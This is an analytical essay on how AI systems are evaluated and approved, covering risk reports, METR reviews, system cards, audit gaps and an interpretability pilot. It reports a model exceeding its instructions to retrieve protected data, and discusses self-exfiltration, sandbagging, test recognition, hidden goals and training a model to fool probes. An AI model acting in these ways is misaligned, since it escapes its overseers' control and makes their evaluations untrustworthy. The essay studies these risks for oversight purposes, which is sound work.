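Each condition scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores. If our bank meets every condition except revocation, its average score is 83% but its result is 0, so the bank can't use the model until it has a plan for withdrawing it.

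The minimum is used because strength in one area often can't make up for weakness in another. Excellent monitoring doesn't help if nobody has the authority to act on what it finds. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) counts appeals, liability and accident reports as oversight that mostly works after the event. To prevent harm, an overseer also needs control, meaning the power to constrain or stop the system.

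Meeting all six conditions doesn't show that a system is safe enough. *The Open-Box Fallacy* says that a full score allows an institution to consider approval but doesn't oblige it to approve. The conditions set no acceptable failure rate, so much of the case for approval still depends on calculations like the rule of three. Scoring each condition as 0 or 1 also hides some difficult judgements, such as how many refused applicants must be able to appeal before appeal counts as available.

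The paper's use of experimental evidence is less convincing. It relies on the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported. Their experiment tested whether researchers could repair a model, so it is weak evidence about whether understanding a model would help someone decide whether to approve it.

Overseers still need some understanding of the system under any of these schemes. Manheim and Homewood argue that overseers must know a system's inputs, outputs and main components, and how it responds to different kinds of change, or they won't recognise a failure. They also say interpretability tools can help. But much of the information an overseer needs is like a speedometer reading, which drivers rely on without being able to explain the engine.

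### Monitoring after approval

Medicine has strict rules for approving devices but does much less to monitor them afterwards. A 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that the documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices (9.0%) contained a prospective post-market study, which follows new cases after the device goes on sale. *The Open-Box Fallacy* rates medicine highly for scope, independent checks and accountability, but poorly for monitoring. It gives lending the same low rating, because applicants may learn why a bank refused them but not whether its model is getting worse.

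Manufacturers may monitor some of the other 630 devices without reporting it in these documents, but a hospital usually can't tell from the documents whether a device is monitored. A rule that bases approval on the lowest score would block most of these devices. That seems too strict when a doctor would spot a device's mistakes immediately, but sensible when mistakes such as a missed tumour could go unnoticed for years.

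Utah is trying a more gradual form of approval. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began there in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human checks become lighter in three stages:

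- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the rate of bad ones is probably below 3%. If she finds nothing wrong with the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. Those limits are reasonable for acne creams, where most mistakes are minor and a patient can stop the treatment, but they would be too high for chemotherapy.

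The weekly sample can catch a later change. Suppose it contains 50 prescriptions and an update makes 2% of all prescriptions bad. One week's sample would include at least one bad prescription 64% of the time, and four weeks of samples would 98% of the time. But by then many patients might have received the wrong cream.

All of these figures depend on the physician noticing mistakes. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who has to approve automated decisions can end up providing only the appearance of oversight. For example, rosacea can look like acne, and a physician who sees only a poor photograph might approve the wrong treatment every time. Following some of the patients for a few months would be a better test than asking whether a physician agreed with the AI.

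### "It can't" and "it wouldn't"

Unlike a medical product approved for a short list of treatments, a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that developing such a model still doesn't give anyone general permission to use it. Each hospital or bank that builds the model into its work would need approval for that use.

This makes sense for ordinary faults, but someone also has to judge the model itself, because some harms don't depend on what a hospital or bank does. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude Mythos 5 took its unsanctioned actions while trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. No business customer was involved. A developer may also use a model inside the company, with fewer restrictions, before anyone else can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from customers' use is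 unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use.

The two main arguments that a model is safe in this wider sense are that it lacks the abilities needed to do serious harm and that it has no tendency to do it. Suppose a developer worries that its model might copy itself to computers outside the company. If the model fails even when testers ask it to do this and give it every assistance, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the developer has to argue that it would never do so without being asked.

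Both arguments claim that something is absent, but the first is easier to support. Testers can give the model tools, extra training and many attempts. They can also test it on easier tasks that any escape would require, and if it fails those, it will presumably fail to escape. Most importantly, a model that lacks an ability lacks it everywhere, whether or not it recognises the test. Testers still have to rule out sandbagging, and the UK auditing game suggests that brief training on correct answers can help. After that, capability tests can support the first argument without anyone examining the model's activations.

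The argument that a model wouldn't do harm has to cover every situation that matters, including those where the model has a good chance of getting away with it. Asking the model to attempt harm doesn't test this, because the claim is about what it does unasked. A single case can refute the claim, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that the model would go beyond its instructions in some circumstances. But a series of test runs without such an incident wouldn't have shown that the model always follows its instructions if it could recognise a test.

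### Capability tests are running out

The easier way to argue for approving a system is to show that its abilities are limited, but this is becoming more difficult. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. A test shows a limit only if the model fails it, and METR concluded that its tasks could not put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do.

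METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread complicated instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. It also relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. These are sensible grounds for a forecast, but weaker evidence than a set of tasks the model clearly can't do.

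Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report, notes that the company's best tests of automated research have "saturated", meaning that models score too highly for the tests to tell them apart.

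### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic uses both arguments in its report. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without the company knowing. If the second claim is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe.

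The report gives four grounds for thinking that such misalignment is very unlikely:

- Anthropic's experience with its earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training that the current models received
- the results of its alignment tests

In the headings, each of these alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the combination supports "very unlikely". Combining moderate evidence is reasonable if the pieces would fail for different reasons. But a model that hides its goals well could undermine both the alignment tests and the company's confidence in its earlier models. The report lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

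Earlier models also provide limited evidence because there are so few of them. Suppose a developer examined 20 models and found no severe misalignment. Even if the examination was perfect and the next model resembles the others, the rule of three only gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 15% on the chance that the next model is severely misaligned.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also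 thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its conclusion matters for later models because an argument based on a model's limited ability no longer holds once a model gains that ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company had already raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". If the next model can do much more, the argument for its safety will have to rely far more on the same evidence about its intentions.

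METR had much greater access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

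Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to certify such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks because training taught them to game the tests, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the companies. This seems a more realistic first step than a certificate, given how much of METR's own evidence remains private.

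### What system cards offer

Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it, and some cards now include evidence from inside the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic compared the model's features before and after the later stages of training. Some of the features that grew most were associated with fake or suspicious situations, which suggested that training had made the model more alert to tests. The researchers then suppressed activations associated with recognising a test and reran the behavioural tests. Some of these suppressions made the model misbehave more often, so its ordinary test results had probably slightly overstated how well it behaved.

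Such evidence, like the figures on test recognition in the card for Mythos 5.2, helps readers judge how far to trust a behavioural result. It doesn't explain why a model behaves well or show that the model has no hidden goal. Its main use in approval so far has been to expose weaknesses in other evidence, which is valuable but falls well short of the mechanistic understanding people often ask for.

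### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu think lawmakers have made the problem worse by writing rules as if better evidence already existed. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule relies on and the access independent evaluators can get. They rank access in five levels, from asking a model questions to inspecting it with state powers. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it may be true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

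One paper graded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary policies, and found that outside evaluators couldn't fully check the claims of any of them. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it mostly covers things that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. California's SB 53 was among the worst. It requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but doesn't require anyone else to verify what they report.

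The grades are less objective than the definition suggests. SB 53 accepts developers' own tests and documents, and an outside evaluator could obtain similar evidence. Seth and Sankarapu give SB 53 the lowest grade because that evidence can't establish the underlying safety claims. The grade therefore partly reflects what they think the law should require, as they acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts, and they say SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it allows fines.

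They also acknowledge that some lawmakers may have wanted good procedures and never expected proof. But these objections don't refute their main complaint, which is that a company can comply with a law about catastrophic risk even though nobody outside the company can confirm that the risk is low.

### A pilot with thresholds

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which evaluators check internal evidence as well as behaviour. It has six parts:

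1. **A testable claim.** The developer might claim that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. **Three kinds of internal evidence.** A probe detects such requests from the model's activations. An intervention identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse less often. A comparison shows that the relevant direction or components appeared during safety training.
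3. **Thresholds set in advance.** The probe needs an AUC of at least 0.95. Removing the components must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference between before and after training must be greater than zero.
4. **A secure environment.** The evaluator repeats the analysis on a sealed system, so the weights and training data stay secret.
5. **A fixed computing budget.** One example is a day's use of a single H100, a powerful AI chip.
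6. **Publication.** The evaluator reports the result even if the evidence doesn't hold up.

Companies could agree to stricter thresholds but not to weaker ones. This guards well against a developer choosing a test it already knows it can pass, and the duty to publish prevents it from hiding a failure.

The thresholds are more doubtful. If the refusal rate averages 98% with a standard deviation of two points, removing the components would only have to reduce it to 95%. That would show that the components contribute to refusals but leave most refusals unexplained. The standard for the probe is stricter. On the false denials of hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, their probe would meet it for only one of eight models.

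The pilot also doesn't match the argument for it. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence mainly because behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden goal. But the pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test cases, such as whether the model refuses certain requests. Evaluators can already learn a good deal about refusals from ordinary testing, and they can't rule out a hidden goal by going through test cases. The pilot could usefully teach them how to reproduce internal evidence, but it wouldn't directly verify the claims that worry its designers most.

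Seth and Sankarapu believe that evaluators can already run probes and smaller interventions securely on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they describe the full set of checks as an aspiration for models above about 405 billion.

### Objections to the pilot

Seth and Sankarapu argue that better behavioural tests would be enough only for well-defined properties such as bias. Others think such tests would be enough in general, since regulators approve aircraft and medical devices by estimating how often they fail. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a device can fail, whereas nobody knows the corresponding limits for an advanced AI model. Not knowing these limits is also the main difficulty with applying Levy and Perl's statistical bound to a general-purpose model.

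Others object that interpretability is too immature, which is why the pilot is voluntary. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of unreliable assurance with another that looks more scientific. A developer could even train a model to produce activations that satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu hope that three separate kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one. If the pilot fails, they want governments to demand less ambitious claims rather than accept weaker proof of the same ones.

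Giving evaluators more access might not be enough to justify approving a system. Seth and Sankarapu point out that evaluators with full access to a model's weights still can't read its goals from them.

The last objection is that developers should limit the damage a model can do, whatever its goals, as our bank would by capping an agent's transfers. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such limits control the risk only while they hold, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself. This defends the pilot better than it defends the laws. If a strict limit would keep people safe, a regulator could ask for evidence about the limit without requiring proof of the model's goals.

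Seth and Sankarapu would reconsider their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden goals before release without internal evidence, or if their three kinds of internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at identifying misaligned models. AuditBench gives some support to the first possibility because its best tools were black-box methods, but researchers had planted all of its hidden behaviours.

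### Where the two position papers agree

*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues against making interpretability the test for approval, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't verify what governments want to know. They sound like opponents, but most of their disagreement is about which question to ask:

| | *The Open-Box Fallacy* | Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|---|
| What needs evidence | One use of a system | One claim about a model |
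| Well-defined properties, such as bias | Outside checks are enough | Behavioural tests are enough |
| Hidden goals | Internal evidence is probably the most direct signal | Internal evidence is necessary but not yet sufficient |
| If nobody can check | Don't approve autonomous, high-stakes use | Don't write laws as if someone could |

By both papers' standards, our bank could use its loan model without a mechanistic explanation if the tests were good enough, but a clean test record would not prove that an agent with access to the bank's money has no hidden goal. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Seth and Sankarapu say something close to this about hidden goals, but they accept that nobody can yet rely on such evidence alone.

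The choice of question has practical consequences in the last row. Rewording a law would make it more accurate about what developers can prove, but it wouldn't settle whether to approve the agent. *The Open-Box Fallacy* settles this with a rule that, where no adequate check exists, a system may advise a named person who takes responsibility but may not act alone on important matters. Under that rule, a model whose developer could no longer argue that it lacked dangerous abilities might still draft letters for the bank's staff to read. It could not run the bank's computers unsupervised until someone found a way to check that it wouldn't misuse them.
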